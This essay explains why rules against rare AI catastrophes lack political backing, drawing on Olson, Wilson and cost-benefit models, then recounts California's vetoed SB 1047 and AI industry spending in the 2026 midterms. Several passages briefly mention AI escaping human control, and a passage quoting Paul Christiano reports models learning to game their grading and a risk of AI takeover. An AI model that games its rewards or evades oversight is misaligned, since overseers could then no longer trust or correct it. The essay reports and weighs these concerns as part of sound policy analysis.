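# Why rules against rare AI catastrophes find few backers, and how other fields have overcome the same problem

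## Background: how a worthwhile safeguard can lack backers

Governments regulate many dangers that hurt people every week, such as bad wiring and drunk driving. It is harder to win support for rules against a danger that may strike once in a century, or never. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised this old problem again, because some researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could kill millions of people, either by helping somebody make a lethal virus or by escaping human control.

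A catastrophe-specific rule is one whose main purpose is to prevent rare AI disasters with mass deaths or very large damage, rather than everyday harms such as biased hiring software. Such a rule might require frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risk of such disasters were still voluntary, and counted 12 companies that published or updated safety plans of this kind in 2025.

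Economists call a safeguard underprovided when people get less of it than would be worth its cost to everyone affected. Whether AI safeguards are underprovided is disputed, but there are well-understood reasons why they could be, most of which predate AI.

### Public goods and who organises

A public good protects everyone once somebody supplies it, whether or not they paid. The textbook example is a lighthouse, which guides every ship in range, including those whose owners paid nothing. Each owner therefore does best by free-riding, which means letting others pay and still benefiting. But if every owner free-rides, nobody builds the lighthouse, even though each would rather have paid a share than go without.

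Governments can solve this with taxes and laws, but somebody must first persuade them to, and that work has the same problem as the lighthouse. The American economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it. Olson pointed out that when a lobby wins a law, everyone on its side gains, including those who contributed nothing, so members of a group are tempted to free-ride on their own lobby.

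In Olson's argument, a political victory costs C to win and is worth V to the whole group, and one member's share of the gain is F. That member will pay for the victory alone only if F × V is greater than C. In a group of five equal firms, F is one fifth, so any single firm would pay for the whole campaign if victory were worth more than five times its cost. In a group of 300 million citizens, F is close to zero, and no victory is valuable enough for one citizen to pay for it alone. Small groups whose members each have a large stake therefore tend to organise, while large groups whose members each have a small stake tend not to, even when the large group has much more at stake in total. Olson thought big groups overcame this mainly by compulsion, as when a union makes membership a condition of the job, or by offering members something outsiders cannot have, such as cheap insurance.

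Olson's theory predicts less activism than actually occurs. Some environmental groups have very large memberships, and people join them for reasons that have little to do with their own share of the clean air. His argument is best read as an account of the difficulty large groups face in organizing, and of what they need to overcome it, whether money, conviction or some private benefit.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

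Fifteen years later the political scientist James Q. Wilson edited *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of American agencies, in which he sorted regulation by who bears its costs and who benefits. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), reports that Wilson found it much too simple to say that regulated industries always get their way. He thought the outcome depended on whether a policy's costs and benefits each fell on a few identifiable parties or on nearly everyone, which gives four cases. The examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a textbook on political analysis.

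| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest group politics: workplace safety, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: price supports for sugar growers | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security, the US public pension, in 1935 |

Catastrophe-specific AI rules belong in the top right cell because a handful of developers would pay for the tests, audits and delays, while everyone else would be slightly less likely to die. Wilson thought such a law passes only if a skilled person takes it up on behalf of people who are not organised to speak for themselves. He called that person an entrepreneur, and later writers usually say policy entrepreneur. The entrepreneur exposes a scandal or seizes on a crisis, puts the industry on the defensive,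 and ties the rule to something nearly everyone values, such as health or clean water. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the usual example.

According to the textbook chapter, proposals usually fail when only the opponents have organised. The way out is to organise the beneficiaries too, which moves the issue into the top left cell, where two lobbies fight each other. Opponents do best to delay and call for more study, since public attention fades. Future victims are hard to organise because they do not yet know who they are, which the chapter illustrates with the future victims of gun violence.

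Wilson's table has weaknesses that matter for AI. DeLong passes on an objection from another reviewer, the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when, as is common, nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Developers might pass the cost of testing on to millions of customers, which would make it diffuse. Or the tests might be cheap for a large developer and ruinous for its smaller rivals, which would give the large developer a reason to lobby for the rule. The textbook chapter replaces Wilson's axes with the question of which sides have organised, on the ground that politics itself decides who pays. The people who draft an AI rule therefore partly decide its place in the table. If taxpayers fund the testing, for instance, the costs spread out and developers have less reason to fight the rule.

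### A rule in numbers

A hypothetical rule shows how lopsided the stakes can be. Complying with it costs five firms $20 million each per year, or $100 million in total. Without the rule, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that AI causes a disaster that kills a million people. The rule cuts that chance by a tenth. For simplicity, all the deaths occur in the United States, which has 330 million people.

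A 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so cutting that chance by a tenth saves 100 expected lives a year. To compare lives with dollars, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies get such figures by asking people, or by looking at how much more employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. At roughly $10 million per life, the 100 expected lives the rule saves each year are worth $1 billion, ten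 times what the rule costs.

Spread over 330 million people, that $1 billion is about $3 each. Half an hour spent writing to a legislator is worth more than that to a citizen, and her letter will hardly change the outcome. By Olson's test, she would pay the rule's whole $100 million cost only if she personally received at least a tenth of the billion. If one of the five firms ran a $5 million lobbying campaign with an even chance of killing the rule, it could expect to save $10 million in the first year alone, so it would pay for the campaign without help from the other four.

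Each firm has little financial reason to adopt the safeguards on its own. If each of the five accounts for a fifth of the danger, a firm that acted alone would spend $20 million and save 20 expected lives, worth $200 million, but nearly all of that benefit would go to strangers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, argues that companies have good reasons to protect their customers, who can take their money elsewhere, and weaker reasons to protect bystanders. Competition makes this worse if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, because testing takes time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield grant that such an advantage may not exist in AI, since latecomers can copy others and learn from their mistakes. They also think that most people in these companies care about more than profit and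 would like to be more careful, provided their rivals were too. A firm in that position might welcome a rule that bound all five, so the firms that bear the costs would not necessarily all oppose it.

### What rarity adds

The argument so far would apply to any rule that burdens a few and benefits many, including rules against ordinary pollution, and many of those have passed. Rules against rare catastrophes face a further obstacle, which Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, named in his 2016 article "The Tragedy of the Uncommons". The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders or fishers each take a little too much from a shared resource until they ruin it. According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's outline of a lecture by Wiener, societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons because they see the fish run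 out and learn from it. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that has never happened, or from one that leaves too few survivors to apply the lesson.

Wiener attributes the neglect to three mechanisms. The first, which he calls the unavailability heuristic, is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented event has none. The second is mass numbing, in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a disaster that kills a million people does not feel a thousand times worse than one that kills a thousand. The third is underdeterrence, in which threats of lawsuits or punishment lose their force if the catastrophe would bankrupt the culprit or destroy the courts.

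According to Wiener, the public often worries more than experts about familiar hazards, while experts worry more about "uncommons" risks. That explains why a politician who follows public opinion will hear little about uncommons risks. The experts could still be wrong, and Wiener warns that careless precaution can misplace priorities or cause a different catastrophe.

Put together, the economics and the psychology yield four obstacles, and the invented rule shows the size of each:

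- Concentrated costs give each firm $20 million a year's worth of reason to fight a rule that each citizen has $3 worth of reason to want.
- There are no identifiable victims, so no bereaved parent can testify for the rule, and a statistic moves people less than a name and a face.
- Electoral horizons are short: over a four-year term the chance of the disaster is 0.4 per cent without the rule and 0.36 per cent with it, so a politician who backs the rule will almost certainly have nothing to show for it at the next election.
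- The losses are uninsurable, because a million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, more than insurers could cover or a firm could pay, and so neither premiums nor the fear of lawsuits makes the firms as careful as the danger warrants.

### How much prevention would be worth buying

Several economists and philosophers have run calculations like the one above with real estimates. Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government should spend on preventing a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They want an argument that does not depend on the moral weight of future generations, so they count only lives that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count.

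Their list of measures covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Only up to $10 billion of that is for AI safety research and governance work. They suppose that the full list lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people in a world of fewer than 9 billion would give each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at the lowest official value, $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted for ten years at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in official use, it is still worth $646 billion, which is more than the measures cost. With assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

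The case for the measures depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world and suggest that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them, but they do not derive the figure. They call this a low bar and concede that a full defence would need more room than they have. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures would break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves little margin for error unless one also accepts their more generous assumptions.

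Shulman and Thornley agree with Olson about why governments do not already spend the money. A safer world is in many people's interest, they write, but "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", and politicians and regulators have little incentive either. They look to altruists willing to take on the burden of campaigning for the sake of others, a role close to that of Wilson's entrepreneur. Taxpayers would fund most of the measures on their list, so the list would meet indifference more than organised resistance. The invented rule would face both, because five firms would have to pay for it.

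The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. His starting point is Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. In his model, society divides its income between consumption now and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. The best division satisfies a simple equation:

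spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Value of life is the value of an average American's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 180, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of national income.

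That is his rough lower bound. In the baseline of his full model, the risk is 1 per cent, spending could remove at most half of it, and a sum equal to one year's output would remove a quarter of it. The optimum is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent, and in about 65 per cent of the runs it was at least 1 per cent, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year.

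In 33 per cent of the runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. Jones shows that this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives exposed to the removable risk, as a multiple of annual output. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, but it would fall below 1 if the risk were ten times smaller or the spending five times less effective. The 8.1 per cent therefore reflects the ranges Jones chose to draw from. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of AI safety work removes, and the best amount to spend depends on that number about as much as on the risk itself.

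Jones's model has a single representative person who bears the costs and receives the benefits, so free-riding cannot arise in it. But Jones compares the real AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves all of them worse off (Gilson 2026). Each laboratory reasons that the race will go on even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in. Among other measures, Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

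### Whether anything is underprovided

All of this assumes that the danger is real and that the rule reduces it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute much of that in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI, like electricity, to be powerful but to spread through the economy over decades and remain open to human control throughout. They expect the usual tools of safety engineering, along with defences outside the AI model, to deal with most accidents and misuse. They also think that some precautions would backfire. A law that allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure, which could leave society more fragile. They more readily support measures that improve the evidence or make society more resilient whichever way AI develops.

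At the other end is Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" ("'Sock puppets'", Forbes Australia, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Surveys fall in between. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley caution that in an earlier survey small changes in wording moved researchers' forecasts implausibly far, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these figures.

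The results for the invented rule differ greatly between the views. In the last row, Christiano's "high" means a 10 per cent chance over three years, which is an illustrative reading. The disaster in that row still kills only a million people, far fewer than a takeover might.

| View | Yearly chance of the disaster | Cut made by the rule | Expected lives saved a year | Yearly value minus the $100 million cost | Gain per citizen |
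|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 in 1,000 | a tenth | 100 | +$900 million | $3 |
| The risk is tiny | 1 in 100,000 | a tenth | 1 | −$90 million | 3 cents |
| The rule does not work | 1 in 1,000 | none | 0 | −$100 million | nothing |
| The risk is high | about 1 in 29 | a tenth | about 3,450 | +$34 billion | $105 |

If the rule cuts the risk by a tenth, it pays for itself whenever the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the rule pays for itself by removing just one hundredth of the risk. The rule can therefore be worth having even for a fairly sceptical legislator. Someone who sees a 90% chance that there is no danger and a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 would be exactly indifferent to a rule that cuts the risk by a tenth. But this arithmetic leaves out the possibility, raised by Narayanan and Kapoor, that a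 rule makes things worse, and a small chance of that could mean the rule is not worth having.

Better evidence would settle much of this, but it is slow to arrive. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Lobbying is a poor substitute for the missing evidence because each firm's bill is $20 million in every row of the table. The firms therefore have the same reason to oppose the rule whether it is useless or worth hundreds of times its cost, and a citizen stands to gain at most about $105 a year in any row.

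## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the AI industry's election spending

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which was much like the invented rule above, with the costs falling on a few large developers. (He is not the law professor Jonathan Wiener, who wrote about "uncommons" risks.) Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Politicians in Washington then tried to stop states from passing such laws, and the dispute carried over into the congressional elections of November 2026.

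### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further to adapt it, would have taken on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A start-up building on another company's model would therefore nearly always have stayed outside the law.

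The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

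SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut down the model and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer would have to publish it with trade secrets removed. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release one that carried an "unreasonable risk" of doing so. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and cloud companies would have to find out who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

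The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million, plus any damages. These sums are tiny next to the $10 trillion loss in the invented example, so most of the protection would have had to come from the plans, the audits and the courts' power to order a developer to stop.

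### Who would have paid

When the legislature voted, the bill may not have applied to anyone. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on using computing power as a trigger for regulation, found no model officially reported above 10^26 operations as of July 2024. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly said the bill targeted models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two publicly available models above that threshold by April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

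The number of paying companies would have been much smaller than that. One company can train several models, and a covered model also had to cost $100 million. Fewer models of a given size will cost that much as computing gets cheaper. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the bill, describes five or six companies trading the lead, with about ten more close behind. A fair guess is that a couple of companies would have paid at the start and about 15 by the late 2020s.

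The cost to each is harder to estimate. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it had applied its plan to two product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. It added that most frontier developers had such plans and that 16 companies had promised to publish theirs. The paperwork would have added little cost for those companies. Their larger burden would have been legal exposure, since courts could have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and nobody knew how they would rule.

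The bill would also have burdened some people its thresholds exempted. Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, and many small companies and universities build on them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable after a stranger altered it. He said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that the bill would probably have shut out everyone building on open-source models, including nonprofits like his own. If Meta had stopped releasing models, its users would have lost access to new ones, even though the law would not have applied to them.

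### The two sides

More than 150 companies, groups and individuals took a position on the bill. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a legislative tally quoted in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, several trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Some opponents had no training runs that the bill would affect. Fortune (2024) listed the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li among the critics, along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist.

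Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom against the bill. They argued that methods for measuring these risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring deepfakes and misinformation. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, agreed with them, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. The American Prospect examined the 20 largest career contributors to each of three signatories from Silicon Valley (Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna). It found that leading AI companies and investors, including their employees, had given $2.7 million, and that software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together that was nearly half of the money from those top contributors. But these companies are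 also among the largest employers in the three districts, which would have given the members a reason to sign even without the donations.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in support and named Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, as a backer. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union also supported the bill, and Elon Musk gave it a lukewarm endorsement. Few of these supporters stood to gain more from the bill than any other Californian. They look like the small coalition held together by conviction that Olson would have expected.

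About 350 researchers and executives had earlier signed a Center for AI Safety warning that AI might cause human extinction. One of them was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which later opposed the bill. Signing the warning placed no legal obligations on OpenAI, whereas the bill would have made it answerable in court.

### Amendments, votes and the veto

Opposition to the bill grew over the summer of 2024, and Wiener rewrote much of it in August. Many of the changes followed Anthropic's July letter, in which the company declined to support the bill as it stood. Anthropic's main objection was that the state would set safety standards and punish companies for missing them before any harm had occurred, when nobody knew which practices worked. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, with penalties for lying about them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would weigh the quality of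 the plan in deciding whether the company was liable.

Wiener's amendments were a partial compromise. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the concessions. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American courts, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The bill kept mandatory audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

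In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic's preferred approach relied on lawsuits after a disaster, which might deter companies too little. The audits and court orders that worried Anthropic were the parts of the bill that could be used before a disaster.

The amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Its opponents then needed to persuade only the governor, because overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house. In the 80-seat Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

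Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large system doing trivial work. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

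Newsom thought the bill covered too few models, while Mozilla and the start-up investors thought it would burden too many developers. Meeting Newsom's objection would have imposed costs on many more companies, and so created more opponents. His demand for evidence is also hard to satisfy for a disaster that has never happened, a dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. In the same session he signed 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and the labelling of AI content, which protected people who could already complain of harm.

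The polls gave him little guidance because their results conflicted. The most careful one, the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, found 62 per cent of 1,018 likely California voters in favour of the bill and 25 per cent opposed. The institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulation, and gave respondents the arguments from both sides. A month earlier, Adam Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) had found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. His question told voters that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", which fits poorly with the bill's $100 million threshold. A national survey by a co-sponsor of the bill, Economic Security Project Action's *New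 YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), found 80 per cent in favour.

Support for the bill differed by 34 points between the two California polls, and wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Few voters can have known much about the bill. A governor has little to fear from people whose view of a law depends that heavily on how a pollster describes it, whereas the companies and investors opposing the bill knew what they wanted.

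### The attempt to stop state laws

Newsom signed a lighter successor, SB 53, in 2025, after Anthropic (2025) had endorsed it. By then some politicians in Washington wanted Congress to forbid states to legislate on the subject, a power lawyers call pre-emption. This appeals to AI companies because a single federal law would spare them from fighting bills state by state. If Congress forbade state rules and wrote none of its own, the companies would have no rules of this kind to follow.

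In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a federal budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59 per cent of 1,022 voters opposed the ban, and that Republican voters opposed it by 50 per cent to 31. Common Sense Media is not a neutral source, since it campaigns on children's safety, but the Senate also opposed the ban, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. The ban would have overridden protections for children as well as rules about catastrophes, and 70 per cent of voters in the poll objected to it because of its effect on children. Supporters of catastrophe-specific rules therefore benefited from an alliance they could not have built by themselves.

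In December 2025, President Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, an executive order described in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband, from states that had such laws. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud. This exempted laws against harms with obvious victims, but rules specific to catastrophes could still be challenged.

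By June 2026 there was no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld any money under the order, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Illinois went furthest, with a requirement for yearly independent audits of large frontier developers that passed the legislature almost unanimously, became law in July 2026 and takes effect in 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September California followed with a system for certifying outside evaluators, but developers don't have to use one. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, so its opponents delayed compulsory audits by at least two years but did not stop them from becoming law.

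### Election money on both sides

The industry also spent money on elections. The Campaign Legal Center calculated in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterms. That is less than half of one per cent of the American AI market's 2025 revenue, which the centre puts at roughly $41 billion. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

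The total combines spending by two camps with different aims. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Public First, which started a few months later, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

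Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund and spent heavily against a few candidates who favoured regulation, to deter other politicians from supporting it. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a law on the safety of large AI models and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

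AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. The table shows the AI money in some of the closer contests. These figures exclude the crypto industry's spending.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
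| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost in November |
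| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Most of these figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and the two South Carolina totals are from White and Stan. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races then called, with $74.7 million spent on the losers. But about $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, and the AI spending she lists for the nine defeats totals only about $7 million. Her later tally, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), found that Fairshake alone had spent $154.5 million, about half of it on candidates who lost.

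The AI groups lost less partly because they had pulled back from contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. After the Bores primary, Leading the Future put most of its money into seats its candidates were sure to win, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

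The results were not a victory for Public First either. It outspent its rival by nearly two to one in the Bores race and lost, and most Republicans backed by either camp were defeated in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The national swing was so strong that nobody can say how much the AI money changed any November result. It is safer to conclude that an industry with a great deal at stake could pay for a campaign and still not get the Congress it wanted.

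### Why data centres moved voters

Data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models, were the AI issue with the clearest effect at the polls. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited voters' anger about them with helping to shape key races. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day, according to Stan, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. The ballot results may overstate opposition elsewhere, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

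Opponents of a data centre face almost none of the disadvantages that supporters of a catastrophe-specific rule do. The neighbours know it will affect them, and they can see the building site. Suppose a data centre costs 2,000 nearby households a total of $10 million in noise, higher power bills and lower house prices. Each household then has $5,000 at stake, compared with the $3 that each citizen stood to gain from the hypothetical rule. The households live close together and can fill a council meeting, and a ballot measure lets them decide the question themselves. In Wilson's table, the dispute belongs under interest group politics.

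Some of this anger may spill over into support for safety rules. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the public despised both the building boom and AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". But blocking a data centre does not require anyone to test a model, and a politician can satisfy the residents who oppose one without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

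### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. In the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition for the day. The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI, casting safety advocates, most of them sincere, as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. Established companies may welcome compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business, and they know far more about the technology than legislators do, which helps them shape the details of a law. R Street argues that they have a motive, since new entrants keep catching up and prices for AI of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since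 2023. It would rely more on private standard-setters and insurers.

The record of SB 1047 doesn't fit the idea that established companies want regulation to protect them from start-ups. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the most established AI companies, and all three fought the bill. R Street itself signed a letter asking Newsom for a veto, alongside several tech industry groups (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). The bill's thresholds placed the direct costs on the richest developers and exempted almost everyone else, whereas a company seeking protection from start-ups would have wanted the costs to fall on smaller developers.

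The charge is stronger against Anthropic, which already had a safety plan and could comply cheaply. In its August letter, Anthropic complained that some companies had still not adopted such plans, and SB 1047 would have forced them to. A company can benefit a good deal from a rule that raises its rivals' costs and hardly changes its own. But Anthropic's rivals at the frontier were mostly larger than it was, and in its July letter it asked for a lighter bill, with no new regulator and less power for the state to intervene. It also wanted the agency to be able to raise the threshold, which would have exempted more of its smaller competitors.

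Regulatory capture can also consist of blocking or removing rules. A small, organised group may lobby for a law that benefits it by cancelling other people's regulations, and this was one of Leading the Future's aims when it spent millions on candidates. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of buying a favourable law with its donations has the same grounds for suspecting Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman.

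Anthropic's conduct fits Olson's account in two ways. Its leaders may believe their own warnings, and so value the reduction in risk well beyond the company's share of the benefit. Or they may want every competitor held to precautions that Anthropic already pays for, as Askell and colleagues suggested a careful company would. Both motives would lead to the same letters and donations, and a company can easily have both. Anthropic's response to a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals would help to tell the two motives apart.

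## Two California laws of 2025: one with identifiable victims, one without

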